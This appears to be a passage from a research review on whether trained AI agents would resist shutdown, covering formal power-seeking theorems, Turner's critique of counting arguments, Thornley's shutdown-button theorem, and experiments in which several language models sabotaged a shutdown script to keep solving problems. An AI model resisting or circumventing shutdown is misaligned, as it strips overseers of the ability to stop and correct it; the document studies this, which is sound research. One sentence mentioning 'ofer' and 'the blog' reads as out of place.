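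Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown differently from Turner's models, and the difference matters a great deal here. In the seven-state world, an agent that shuts down collects the shutdown state's reward at every later step. Krakovna and Kramar let it collect that reward only once, and they assume that no reward is negative. After that the agent gets zero for ever, so nothing that could happen to a running agent is worse than being off.

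In this example, the agent can either shut down or move to one of three states where it can stay. The rewards are IID and uniform over the range shown, and γ is 0.99. The last two columns give the probability that staying on is optimal.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown reward counts once | Shutdown reward repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9999998 | 0.75 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.015 | 0.75 |

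Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's preferences if the shutdown reward repeats at every step. But if the agent receives that reward only once, whether it prefers shutdown depends almost entirely on where zero is set. When every reward is negative, for example, the agent prefers to shut down because it then receives one negative reward instead of an endless series of them.

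Splitting the shutdown state also has little effect when the reward is counted only once. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a million shutdown states, staying on is still optimal with probability 0.999999. If the shutdown rewards repeated, the probability would be about 0.000003. Krakovna and Kramar's model is much less sensitive to the number of shutdown states, but only because it adds an assumption about the value of being off. They list non-negative rewards among the simplifying assumptions they want future work to relax.

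They also assume that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. Their argument also requires the reverse, that the agent could not have reached the unvisited states during training. This holds for CoinRun levels that have the coin in a different place. But suppose the agent could have gone through a certain door in training and always walked past it. If a rearrangement of the rewards gives the room behind that door a huge reward, walking past is no longer optimal, and the new goal no longer fits the training behaviour.

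A goal in Krakovna and Kramar's set can assign any non-negative values to the unvisited states, which is the harder problem. They first describe a learned goal as a set of favoured and disfavoured features, but then treat it as a reward function over states for simplicity. In CoinRun, the agent seems to have learned something like "go to the end", which also determines what it does in new levels. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. These agents' goals were unintended, but they carried over from training in a recognisable way.

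If an agent learns to value features of states, rearranging the rewards of individual unvisited states usually produces goals that it could not have learned. Whether it avoids shutdown then depends on which features training taught it to value, not on how many unvisited states a modeller lists. An agent that learned to value finished jobs may avoid shutdown, while one that learned to value following its operator's requests may accept it.

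### Turner's later assessment

Turner now rejects using his early results to predict what trained systems will do. In May 2023 he added a note to his forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He thinks the post gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In his view, reward mostly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and the network need not end up with reward as its goal.

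He still recommended the work on retargetability then as more realistic, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both papers as examples.

There he mainly criticises an argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training to pursue other aims later. According to this argument, many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gives the right answers on the training examples gives wrong answers on most other sums. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice it gets them right.

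This reply also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice from the training-compatible set, although Turner doesn't discuss their paper there. Most reward functions in that set assign arbitrary values outside the training data, just as most functions that fit the sums give arbitrary answers elsewhere. The addition example shows that training can strongly favour a tiny share of the functions that fit the data, so counting the functions that fit is a poor guide to what training will produce. It doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown.

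The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said that his own arguments counted the network's parameter settings. This is better in principle, because training might more easily find a function that many parameter settings implement. The network's architecture also fixes the list of parameters, so a critic can't lengthen it by redescribing the world. Turner replied that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to count the settings this way.

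Turner now accepts a critic's complaint that focusing on optimal policies was misguided, but he still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into goals inside an agent that plans in terms of its own concepts. Researchers would have to discover those concepts and the goals defined over them before using the theorems to make a prediction.

Turner also does not think every way of training an AI is safe. His 2024 criticism concerns systems that nobody deliberately trains to pursue goals on their own. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on tasks that reward results, Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency".

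*Intrinsic power-seeking* suggests that trained agents might come to want power for its own sake. Many tasks involve gaining resources or influence, so training on them repeatedly reinforces power-seeking behaviour, which may persist when it no longer serves the task. This argument depends on which tasks developers use and how the learned behaviour generalises, rather than on counting goals or states. Developers can study both of these factors experimentally.

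### A theorem about a shutdown button

Elliott Thornley offers a theorem that also avoids counting. As Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed.

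One of these assumptions is that the agent cares how it treats the button only because of the results. Suppose it values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 6. Someone presses the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing and 0.1 if it interferes, so interfering raises the expected value from 8 to 9.6. But if the agent also dislikes interfering in itself, and this lowers the value of interfering by more than 1.6, it leaves the button alone.

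To represent that preference, the modeller must record the agent's own actions. ofer added the same kind of detail with the blog, but here it has an obvious purpose, since designers might deliberately train an agent to care whether it has tampered with its off switch. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to Thornley's argument reject the assumption of indifference. For an agent that satisfies this assumption, the theorem identifies the preference that leads to resistance, but it doesn't show how common that preference will be among trained agents.

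### Experiments on shutdown

Thorstad also reviews experiments with language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

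Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests lowered these rates to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. In a follow-up with three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance either by explaining how the models should shut themselves down or by explaining that a more capable system would replace them.

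These experiments measure behaviour and don't test the modelling question. The researchers changed the instructions while the possible endings stayed much the same, so counting endings would have led to roughly the same prediction for every version. The large differences in behaviour suggest that, for these models, their understanding of the task matters more than the number of available endings. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the lasting resistance came from one model.

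*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) comes closer to the theory by changing the rewards. In its first experiment, an agent in a small grid world gets 32 points for reaching a goal square, with a discount rate of 0.95, and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. In some versions, accepting shutdown earns a reward. If that reward is large and no signal comes when the agent crosses the shutdown tile, the optimal policy is to keep stepping back onto the tile until one does. The trained agents went on to the goal instead, so the optimal policy predicted their behaviour poorly even in a small world with known rewards.

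The experiment varies the reward for shutdown, but not how finely the agent's goals distinguish outcomes. To test whether this matters, one could train many agents in the same grid world with three ways to finish and one way to shut down. Half of the agents would get a separate random reward for each ending, and the other half would get a single random reward, positive or negative, for staying on. If training found the optimal policies, about 75% of the first group and 50% of the second would avoid shutdown. Repeating the test with several shutdown squares would show whether splitting the shutdown state affects trained agents as it does optimal ones.
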